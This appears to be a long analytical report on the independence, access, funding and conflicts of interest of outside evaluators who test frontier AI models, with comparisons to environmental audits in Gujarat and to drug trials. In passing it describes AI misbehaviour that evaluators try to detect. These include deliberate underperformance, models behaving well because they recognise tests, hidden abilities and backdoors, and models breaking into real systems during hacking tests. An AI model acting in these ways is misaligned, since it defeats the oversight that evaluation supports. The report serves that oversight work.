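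The difference over formal protocols is too large to be due to chance alone, but the reason for it is unclear. Swiss officials may already work under rules that make another protocol seem unnecessary, or they may doubt that one would help. In the American survey, clients who had never had a conflict with an evaluator tended to choose more of the measures, while those who had were more likely to choose mutual understanding or a neutral third party. Schmidli and colleagues suggest that the clients without conflicts may have been naming things they already did.

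### Independence and usefulness

Some clients and evaluators object that strict independence makes evaluations less useful. An evaluator who keeps the client at a distance may misunderstand the programme and write a report that nobody uses. About half of the American clients (18 of 35) said evaluators often did not understand the organisation they were studying. BetterEvaluation, a website with guidance for evaluators, says participatory and joint evaluations can give a team skills and knowledge it lacks.

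Schmidli and colleagues suggest that closer contact with clients can sometimes make evaluators more independent, because clients who trust an evaluator feel less need to interfere. This fits their finding that dissatisfied clients reported more destructive influence, but they did not test whether closer contact reduced it. The British survey gives some reason for caution about closer contact in the early stages, since reports were no less supportive when officials and researchers set the questions together than when officials set them alone.

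In *Evaluation Independence in Organizations* (2013), the evaluation scholar Robert Picciotto treats independence as part of how an organisation is governed. On this view, distance from the client matters less than who appoints the evaluator, sets the budget and controls publication, so an evaluator protected on all three can talk to programme managers every day and still be independent. Schmidli and colleagues cite his later argument that independence also depends on making evaluation more of a profession, and they see accreditation as one way to support it. If evaluators could lose accreditation for slanting a report, they would have more reason not to slant one to win the next contract.

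An evaluation office's independence from managers does not ensure that managers will act on its findings. Devex's *World Bank failing to follow watchdog advice, says IEG report* describes a complaint by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) that the Bank was not following its recommendations well, and notes that only the board can hold managers to them. IEG responded by trying out a procedure in which managers comment on draft recommendations. Caroline Heider, its head at the time, said this would not let managers dictate the advice. If managers then accept more recommendations, outsiders will need to see the earlier drafts to tell whether the recommendations have become more practical or just milder.

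## Who sets the questions and what the AI evaluator may see

The World Bank's evaluation office plans its own work, but an organisation that tests an AI model before release usually needs the developer's agreement on what to test. The developer also decides what the testers may see. In the British survey of academics, reports were more favourable when officials had helped to set the questions, though better programmes might explain some of that gap. AI assessments are too few and too secret for a similar comparison, but developers and evaluators have published enough of their terms to show what an evaluator can find under different arrangements.

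### Three forms of assessment at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three ways the company uses outsiders: independent evaluations, reviews of its own methods, and probing by subject experts.

In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods to reach its own conclusion about one area of risk. OpenAI arranged these evaluations for GPT-5 area by area, including METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete and SecureBio's virology test. Such an evaluation can reveal a danger that the developer never thought to test for. A reassuring result is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to bring it out. The result also does not cover any area for which OpenAI did not arrange an evaluation.

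An evaluator's test also loses its value if the developer can train a model to pass it. SecureBio keeps some of its test questions private, gives developers summary scores instead of results for each task, and forbids them to train on any part of its evaluations. A developer could still read the questions as they arrive at its servers. OpenAI says it provided "zero-data retention" for the GPT-5 tests where needed, meaning it did not store what the testers sent or what the model replied.

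In a methodology review, outsiders examine the developer's own tests. OpenAI used one for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. It wanted to know whether a malicious actor could retrain the model to be dangerous in biology or hacking, so it attempted the retraining itself. Over several weeks it showed outside assessors the test runs and the training method. It changed the method in response to their advice, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. OpenAI did not ask outsiders to repeat the work, on the grounds that few organisations other than the big AI companies have the necessary computing infrastructure and skill.

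Reviewers of this kind can notice that a test measures the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the example of a bioweapons test that really measures general knowledge of microbiology. It also warns that a review of methods cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test. For instance, if a scoring program marked correct answers as wrong, the written method would look fine, but the model would look safer than it was.

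For expert probing, OpenAI invited biology specialists to try out their own scenarios on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, an earlier product that carries out tasks on a computer. They used a "helpful-only" version, which answers even harmful requests. Each then scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. Specialists can tell a workable laboratory procedure from one that only sounds right. But OpenAI set the question and the survey format. Also, an expert's guess about what a novice could do is weaker evidence than a trial with novices.

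### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that the dangers from its models are low, and METR has reviewed several of them. The first, a trial run, was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which argued that there was a very low, but not negligible, risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, answered written questions and let METR interview employees.

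A reviewer in this position starts from the developer's argument. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the section on misalignment (models acting against their makers' intentions) rests on eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A reviewer can ask whether the evidence supports each claim. Claim 7 is that Anthropic has thought sufficiently about the possible threats, so the reviewer can also ask what is missing, but is still working from Anthropic's list.

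METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows how much this approach can find. In its February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the result would have been the same whether all 16 employees put the chance at 1% or at 45%.

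Five employees initially gave a riskier answer. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a "no". METR also thought the follow-ups could bias the survey, since employees might feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in a conversation than in a questionnaire. It also found a gap in the reasoning, because AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it if it carried out all the experiments while people chose the direction.

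METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself and people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. A reviewer can therefore show that a developer's argument is weak, but needs other evidence to judge whether the conclusion is true. If a model has not been released, that evidence cannot include months of public use.

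Reviewers can also miss whatever the developer leaves out or misstates. METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees, and it did not review the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. After the 2025 pilot, METR said it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust and that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review. METR's questions still helped Anthropic notice that its staff had misunderstood one another about the effects of its training methods.

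METR reviewed two sections of the August report, with access to much more data for the second review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published 16 days later, Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Because the two reviews cover different subjects, comparing them cannot show how much the extra data mattered.

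Besides Anthropic's managers, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose Anthropic's board, may ask for an external review of a risk report. It had not done so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR has continued to run its own tests on new models before release, and lists GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

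### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a developer can limit: access to the model, information about it, and time. An evaluator with no access before release has to test the public product, when people are already using it and its safeguards may hide what the model can do.

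With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model prompts and read its responses. How much this reveals depends on what else the developer provides. A model that refuses to answer 100 questions about dangerous viruses may be able to answer all of them or none. Testing a helpful-only version would show which is true, and switching off the filters that block certain prompts and answers might too.

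A model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) can show whether it is underperforming on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), METR used AI to read GPT-5's chain of thought and judged deliberate underperformance unlikely. METR also sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. METR had to trust those answers and assume that the chain of thought reflected what the model was really doing.

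Black-box testers have trouble with rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts at a prompt. The chance that an evaluator sees it at least once in 1,000 attempts is:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 attempts. If a million users each tried the prompt once, about 100 would get the dangerous answer.

Grey-box access includes some of the model's internal information, such as log-probabilities. A model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. If an answer has five tokens, each with a probability of 16%, the model will produce it about once in 10,000 attempts (0.16⁵ ≈ 0.0001). An evaluator can calculate this in a single run instead of sampling until the answer appears. The result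 covers only that exact wording, and the model may be able to say the same thing in many other ways. Grey-box evaluators may also be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) to see whether a hidden ability emerges.

White-box access gives evaluators access to the whole system. They can read and change activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs, and use gradients, which show how a small internal change would affect the output. Researchers using these methods on openly available models have found harmful behaviour that prompting alone had missed. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried these methods on a closed model as of January 2026.

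They combine model access, information and time into three access levels. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | What the evaluator sees | What it takes on trust | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Outputs and reasoning from several versions, including a helpful-only one; the standing instructions given to the model; a description of its safeguards; at least 20 working days | The developer's brief statements about its own test results and training data | Whether prompting brings out dangerous abilities, and whether the safeguards have obvious holes |
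| AL2 (grey-box) | Log-probabilities, fine-tuning, the filters' responses and a detailed description of the developer's tests; at least 20 working days | That the developer ran its tests as described | A firmer upper estimate of what the model can do, and how well the safeguards resist a targeted attack |
| AL3 (white-box) | Activations, gradients and the filters themselves; a breakdown of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts; more than 20 working days | That the records are complete and the model is the right one | Whether the model seems to be hiding abilities, and whether the developer's published results match its records |

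Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly within developers' reach. But some recent assessments did not even meet AL1's time requirement. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they mainly find obvious problems. But over a longer period, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one the evaluator tested.

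The number of weeks also means little without the number of people. In work that METR published in March 2026, one employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal systems. In a similar exercise at OpenAI, published in October, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each supplied one person for three weeks, which doubled the working time.

More of one kind of access only sometimes makes up for less of another. Log-probabilities save time because the evaluator needs fewer samples. But a thousand pages of internal documents are little use to a team with five days to read them. And an evaluator who knows everything about the training data may still miss a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour) that would be much easier to find with white-box access.

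### From testing a model to auditing a company

Charnock and colleagues' levels describe what access a developer gives an evaluator. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how far readers can rely on the result, and they cover the whole company as well as the model. Despite their similar names, the levels on the two scales do not correspond one to one. For example, Brundage and colleagues include logits (the raw scores from which a model's probabilities are calculated) at their lowest level, whereas Charnock and colleagues class them as grey-box access.

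| Level and duration | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance: a few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, some internal documents and interviews with key staff | Most of what the company says, including that its documents match its practice | In three weeks of testing, the auditor found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. |
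| AAL-2, moderate assurance: months | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of computing use and decisions, and interviews across departments | That the areas it did not sample resemble those it did, and that the company is not actively deceiving it | The company's test results hold up when repeated, and it followed its own release rules. |
| AAL-3, high assurance: years | White-box access to all models, and the right to examine any process and interview anyone relevant | That the monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has carried out no secret training run above an agreed size. |
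| AAL-4, very high assurance: continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has found an unknown way to defeat the checks | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them. |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 would be achievable by mid-2026. They thought the two highest levels could be reached in 2027 at the earliest, and only if large investments began soon.

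An accurate test of one model can still give a false picture of the company. A developer may have a well-guarded public model and an internal research model with wider permissions and fewer safeguards. It can also change the risk without changing the model, for example by giving it access to a new tool. At AAL-2, auditors check whether the tested model matches the public product by comparing statistical patterns in their answers.

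Auditors can learn things from documents and interviews that no test of a model can show. For example, a release checklist might require the security team's approval before launch, while the employees involved say that approval usually comes a week after launch. It matters who picks the interviewees, because a developer could pick people who will defend its decisions.

Preparing material for an outsider can also uncover problems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. In August 2026, while collecting transcripts to give METR, it found a fourth case in a batch that the search had missed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

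The employee-like access that Anthropic began giving METR in October could go well beyond AAL-1. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the METR team has six members. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it does. Embedded evaluators will be able to watch models develop during training, follow decisions and talk to staff, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). But Anthropic says no standards yet exist for what they should see. "Employee-like" is also vague, because a lawyer and a training engineer at the same company can open very different files. To place METR's work on either scale, readers would need a list of the systems and records open to it.

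### Access as leverage

A developer that pays an evaluator nothing can still reward or punish it through access. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access, and sometimes for funding. Suppose a nonprofit takes no fees from developers and relies on donations, which it attracts because it can test models before anyone else. If it publishes a harsh report and the developer stops inviting it, it has to test the next model after release, with the safeguards on and other evaluators' results already published. It may then lose donors and staff.

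The developer could punish an evaluator without saying so, by offering five days of access instead of 20, or an older version of the model, and blaming the release schedule. The evaluator might never know whether the schedule was the real reason.

An evaluator also has more to lose the longer it has worked with a developer. When METR reviewed the February risk report, it could draw on answers that Anthropic had already given for METR's review (2026) of an earlier report on Opus 4.6. A new evaluator would have had to start without those answers. This makes METR hard for Anthropic to replace, but METR would also lose years of accumulated knowledge if the relationship ended.

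*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges contrasts this with the position of a government supervisor in a bank, a comparison that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made when he promised to embed evaluators. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reports questions about the field's independence. Gyges is right about the legal position if the access is purely voluntary, but a developer that has publicly promised access would damage its reputation by withdrawing it.

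METR's experience so far suggests that an evaluator can criticize a developer without losing access. In May 2026 METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and five months later Anthropic gave it more access than before. However, METR had agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was very low, so the episode does not show what would happen to an evaluator that called a model too dangerous to release.

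Evaluators have some leverage because few organisations can do this work and a developer may need its assessment to come from a respected one. SecureBio says in its public reports when its access was too limited to judge something, which gives the developer a reason to grant more access next time. This would be more effective if every evaluator did it, since a developer could otherwise turn to a less demanding one.

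### Why developers limit access, and the replies

Security is one reason to limit an evaluator's access. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and inspect its filters learns how to get round its safeguards, and a dishonest one could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Developers also want to protect trade secrets. Researchers have worked out details of a model's internal structure from log-probabilities alone, and an evaluator that works for several companies might unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Deeper access also takes up employees' time, since they have to set up accounts, supervise visitors and answer questions, often just before a launch.

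The Frontier Model Forum says assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary", with particular protection for training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It says the right amount depends on the task. An evaluator who repeats the developer's tests may need the model and full documentation, while an open-ended test may need only a representative version and existing documents. The Forum also says assessors should show that they can protect confidential information before they receive it.

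The worry about security is reasonable, because evaluators that hold secrets from several developers are an obvious target. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can reduce most of these risks without refusing access. Evaluators can use some grey-box and white-box tools through a restricted interface, which keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Developers can also issue accounts that expire, log every file opened, and show the most sensitive documents only on site. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already let outsiders see secrets during mergers, in "clean rooms" that keep the information away from anyone who might exploit it. To save staff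 time, a developer can appoint one person to deal with evaluators and use standard terms instead of negotiating each contract.

Some of the technical solutions are less mature. OpenMined, a software nonprofit, has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to test a system that lets an evaluator run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets. As of January 2026, the system had worked only on small models not used in products.

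Charnock and colleagues also argue that the benefits of deeper access may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often arrange assessments that no law requires. This argument is weak because, although these voluntary assessments show that developers consider the present kind worthwhile, developers might value a deeper one less, especially if it were more likely to find something embarrassing.

The Forum's "minimum necessary" rule has a different problem because someone has to decide what is necessary. METR could not have known that it needed the exact wording of Anthropic's staff survey until it knew how heavily the argument relied on the survey. If the developer decides in advance, it may in good faith leave out the document that matters most. A better test would be whether the evaluator can ask for more as it learns more, and whether readers find out what the developer refused. Since the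 Forum published its position in August 2025, at least two of its members, Anthropic and OpenAI, have promised evaluators much deeper access than the position describes.

### Engagements in 2025 and 2026

The table compares the terms of nine assessments, including Transluce's pilot at OpenAI. It does not cover the Frontier Risk Report, METR's separate exercise with four developers.

| Assessment | Who set the question | Model version | What the evaluator saw | Time | Stated gaps |
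|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 (Charnock and colleagues) | Apollo, on deception | Before release | Black-box access | Less than a week | The model may have behaved well because it recognised the tests. |
| METR on GPT-5, 2025 (METR) | OpenAI arranged the risk areas and METR chose its methods | Before release | Outputs, reasoning and answers to a checklist | Finished by August 2025 | The approach will need considerable work as models improve. |
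| Outside review of gpt-oss tests, 2025 (OpenAI) | OpenAI | Versions that OpenAI had retrained for misuse | Test runs and details of the method | Several weeks | Reviewers did not repeat the experiments. |
| METR on Anthropic's pilot report, 2025 (METR) | Anthropic, through its argument | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, after release | Unredacted drafts, written answers and staff interviews | Published in October 2025 | METR took many answers on trust. |
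| METR on the February report's research section, 2026 (METR) | Anthropic, through its argument | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models | An internal review, survey questions and written answers | 6 March to 27 April | METR saw only summaries of the survey follow-ups. |
| METR on the August report's misalignment section, 2026 (Jurkovic and colleagues) | Anthropic, through its argument | Models covered by the report | The internal version of the report only | Published on 20 October | The review was "relatively lightweight". |
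| METR on the August report's research section, 2026 (METR) | Anthropic's argument, alongside a wider METR assessment | Anthropic's models as of 15 July | A private version of the report and extensive non-public data | Published on 5 November | METR describes the redactions that mattered to its conclusions. |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, 2026 (Anthropic) | Anthropic set the broad role | Models in training as well as finished ones | Employee-like access | Began by October, continuing | No standards exist for what evaluators should see. |
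| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, 2026 | OpenAI and Transluce agreed to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful, at least one of them internal-only | Raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Six weeks from early December | The access is not comparable to an employee's. |

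## Who pays the AI evaluator

Some evaluators of frontier models take money from developers, besides relying on them for access. By late 2026 evaluators' payment policies differed widely. Apollo asks for a market-rate fee, SecureBio asks some firms to cover its costs, and METR refuses company funding but uses the companies' models free of charge. None of them lets a developer's payment depend on the findings, but an evaluator that hopes to work with the developer again still has a reason to please it. The best experimental evidence comes from factory audits in India, where auditors became far more honest once somebody other than the factory chose them, paid them and checked their work. The experiment could not show how much of the improvement came from the change in who paid.

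### Fees, costs and free tokens

OpenAI offers compensation to every outside assessor that tests its models, though some decline it. It may pay for the work directly, subsidise their model use with API credits (prepaid access through a programming interface), or do both. OpenAI says that no payment depends on the results and that outside assessment needs stable funding.

Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair compensation, and that it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay fair market value. It describes this as its current policy and leaves open other arrangements once the field has matured.

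SecureBio decides case by case whether to ask a for-profit firm to cover the cost of an assessment, and each public report states whether the firm paid. An evaluator that only recovers its costs has less to gain from another contract than one that makes a profit, but those costs include salaries, so its staff may still need the work.

METR is funded mainly by donations from foundations, individuals and pooled charitable funds. It also receives support from the UK AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It has accepted no funding from AI companies, but they give it "significant free tokens", which let it use their models without charge. OpenAI counts API credits as compensation, so by OpenAI's definition METR does receive compensation. METR uses the tokens for research, engineering and evaluations. If a developer withdrew them, METR would have to find other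 money to pay for model use or do less of all three.

Taxpayers fund the government institutes. Brundage and colleagues put the UK institute's annual funding at £66 million and its technical staff at more than 100, and say its American counterpart has far less. Such an institute loses no fees over a critical report, but ministers set its budget, and a government trying to attract AI investment may not welcome bad news about an investor.

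Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture involves much larger sums. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so even without Anthropic's payments it would have a commercial interest in its customers trusting AI models.

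| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who sets the fee | Who can end the relationship | Incentive that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's paid assessors | OpenAI | OpenAI makes an offer, which the assessor can decline | Either side | To be invited again |
| Apollo | The client | Apollo asks for the market rate | Either side | To win the next contract |
| SecureBio | The developer, with SecureBio's agreement | SecureBio, at cost or at nothing | Either side | To keep early access, and sometimes to recover costs again |
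| METR | The developer, with METR's agreement | There is no fee, and the developer decides how many free tokens to give | Either side, and donors can stop giving | To keep access, tokens and donors |
| Government institutes | The government, but the developer has to agree to early testing | The government, through the budget | The developer can withdraw access and ministers can cut funds | To keep access and satisfy ministers |
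| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | The two companies | Terms not public | To keep the contract and protect its other AI business |

In every row, the developer has a say in whether the relationship continues. The arrangements differ in what the evaluator would lose if it ended.

### Rules on money and shareholdings

Evaluators' conflict-of-interest policies address the most obvious financial ties. Apollo Research takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, outside the evaluation contracts. Anyone at Apollo with a financial interest in a developer takes no part in assessing that developer. SecureBio lets no developer exercise financial control over its work. METR declines donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, and it discloses in its reports any conflict it could not remove.

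Shareholdings create a conflict of interest that is hard to avoid, because many people who can test these models used to work for the companies that make them. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that former employees often cannot sell their shares for some time, so they can't remove the conflict by selling. Recusal solves the problem but can leave a small organisation short of staff. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that Apollo had about 15 to 20 staff, so two recusals would have removed at least a tenth of them. Anthropic's rule that its evaluators should hold no equity in the company is simpler, but it shrinks the pool of people with inside knowledge.

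Evaluators can also have an interest in a developer without holding shares or receiving a fee, because they may hope to work there. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between evaluators and developers in either direction.

An evaluator's other business with a developer can matter more than the evaluation fee. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the American energy company Enron, earned millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud. American law now restricts the other services that auditors may sell to companies they audit. Apollo's published norms cover grants and investments but do not mention sales of its monitoring tool, which a developer might want to buy. The AI Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer would cover such sales if they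 were large.

Disclosing who funded an evaluation lets readers allow for a conflict of interest. Readers of results on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems for AI, could not do this while OpenAI's funding of it was undisclosed. But a statement that the developer covered the costs does not show how much the evaluator depends on that developer, because the same payment might be 2% of one organisation's income and 60% of another's.

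### Why a ban on contingent fees is not enough

Paying an evaluator $500,000 for a reassuring report and nothing for a worrying one would create an obvious conflict of interest. A fixed fee removes that conflict, but the developer can still respond to a worrying report by hiring someone else next time, and the evaluator knows this while writing.

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, show how paying an evaluator can give a company influence over it. The companies that issue bonds and other securities usually choose and pay the agency. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how, before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency would go to another. Under a 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and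 rating agencies, issuers had to pay up front. An issuer could then no longer withhold payment after an unwelcome rating, but it could still take its next security to another agency.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. Issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. The prospect of repeat work could explain this pattern even without a contingent fee.

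A simple formula gives the price of an honest report:

cost of candour = fall in the chance of renewal × value of future work

The formula omits the fee for the current job because the evaluator receives it whether or not it is candid. A ban on contingent fees therefore does not change how much the evaluator stands to lose by being candid.

The two evaluators in this example are invented. One is a firm that charges fees. If its relationship with a developer continues, it expects three more years of work worth $3 million in fees, or $900,000 after subtracting the costs it would avoid by not doing the work. The other is a nonprofit that takes no fees. It values continued early access at $2 million, made up of $1.5 million in donations that depend on that access and $500,000 in free tokens.

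| | Paid firm | Unpaid nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Value of future work or access | $900,000 | $2 million |
| Chance of renewal after a mild report | 80% | 90% |
| Chance of renewal after a candid report | 50% | 75% |
| Cost of candour | $270,000 | $300,000 |

The nonprofit is less likely than the firm to lose the relationship, but it would lose more if it did, so candour costs it slightly more. Other figures could easily reverse the order. If the firm had no other work for its staff, it would lose closer to the full $3 million in fees, and candour would cost it as much as $900,000.

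The formula also leaves out the rewards of a reputation for honesty. If the nonprofit's candid report brought in $400,000 of new donations, the nonprofit would come out $100,000 ahead and might be tempted to make the report harsher than the evidence justified. A firm with many clients could also gain from candor if those clients wanted an evaluator the public trusted, but it would lose even more if they all preferred a lenient one.

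METR has acknowledged that it feels some of this pressure even though it doesn't take company money. It wrote in its Frontier Risk Report that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise, which included a "silent exit option" for participating companies.

Lowering either number in the formula reduces what an evaluator stands to lose by being candid. An evaluator can limit the share of its income that comes from one developer, which reduces the value of the future work. A developer can commit in advance to several years of payment and access, whatever the reports conclude, although the pressure would return as the contract neared its end. The more thorough solution is for someone other than the developer to choose who gets the next job.

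### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure its emissions on three visits and report to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for a false report, and no audit firm could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row.

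Audit prices were a sign that the safeguards were failing. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They randomly divided factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, into two groups. After they removed factories that turned out not to need an audit, 473 remained.

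| | Usual system (240 factories) | New system (233 factories) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory hired one. | The researchers assigned one at random. |
| Payment | The factory paid, about 24,000 rupees on average. | A central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year. |
| Checks | Auditors expected none. | Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks. |
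| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how well their readings matched the repeat readings. |

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent engineers unannounced to some of those factories to measure how honest auditors were under the usual system. Auditors had reported that 93% of the factories were within the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors had reported readings just under the limit for 73% of factories, which showed compliance without looking suspiciously good.

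Across all pollutants, auditors overstated compliance by 29 percentage points under the usual system and by about five points under the new one, a fall of roughly 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 points less likely to report compliance under the new rules, so the fall was not simply the result of better auditors volunteering for the new system.

Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties. This estimate is less secure than the one for honesty, because a few factories with extreme readings account for part of it. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

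It is unknown how much of this came from central payment, because the four changes were introduced together and the sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that some would have achieved little alone. If a central pool had paid auditors but factories had still chosen them, factories could have kept looking for lenient ones. With random checks but no random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still have been valuable. And an assigned auditor paid 24,000 rupees could not have afforded to do the work.

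Separate evidence suggests that the reward for accuracy helped. When it began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the usual system. However, the researchers did not randomise the reward, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the rise. Unlike the contingent fees that AI evaluators refuse, the reward depended on whether a second team got the same reading, not on whether the factory looked clean.

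Several features of the Gujarat system would be hard to copy for AI. A second team can measure a boiler's smoke again ten days later and expect a similar number. It can also rerun a hacking test on the same version of a model, but it can't check a judgement that the risk of catastrophe is "very low" in the same way. Gujarat also had about 40 audit firms doing much the same job, whereas evaluators of frontier models specialise, and it would make little sense to assign a biosecurity team at random to look for scheming. Gujarat's regulator also punished violations, and about one in ten factories in the sample had their power or water cut off at least once in the year before the trial. More honest reports about AI might change developers' behaviour less if bad results had no consequences.

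Despite these limits, the trial is a reason not to rely on certificates and rotation alone, since Gujarat had both before the trial began. Under the three-year rotation rule, an auditor could still use a reputation for leniency to win its next client.

### Drug trials paid for by manufacturers

Medicine has much more evidence on whether the payer influences results, but it comes from comparing existing studies, not from an experiment. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

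| Outcome | Ratio, sponsored to other studies | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results showed that the product worked | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Conclusions favoured the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Results on harms favoured the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 60% of other studies found that a product worked, about 76% of sponsored studies would. The agreement figure is the most interesting one for evaluators because it compares a study's conclusions with its own results. If conclusions matched results in 90% of other studies, they would match in about 75% of sponsored ones. The harms figure is too uncertain to show a difference.

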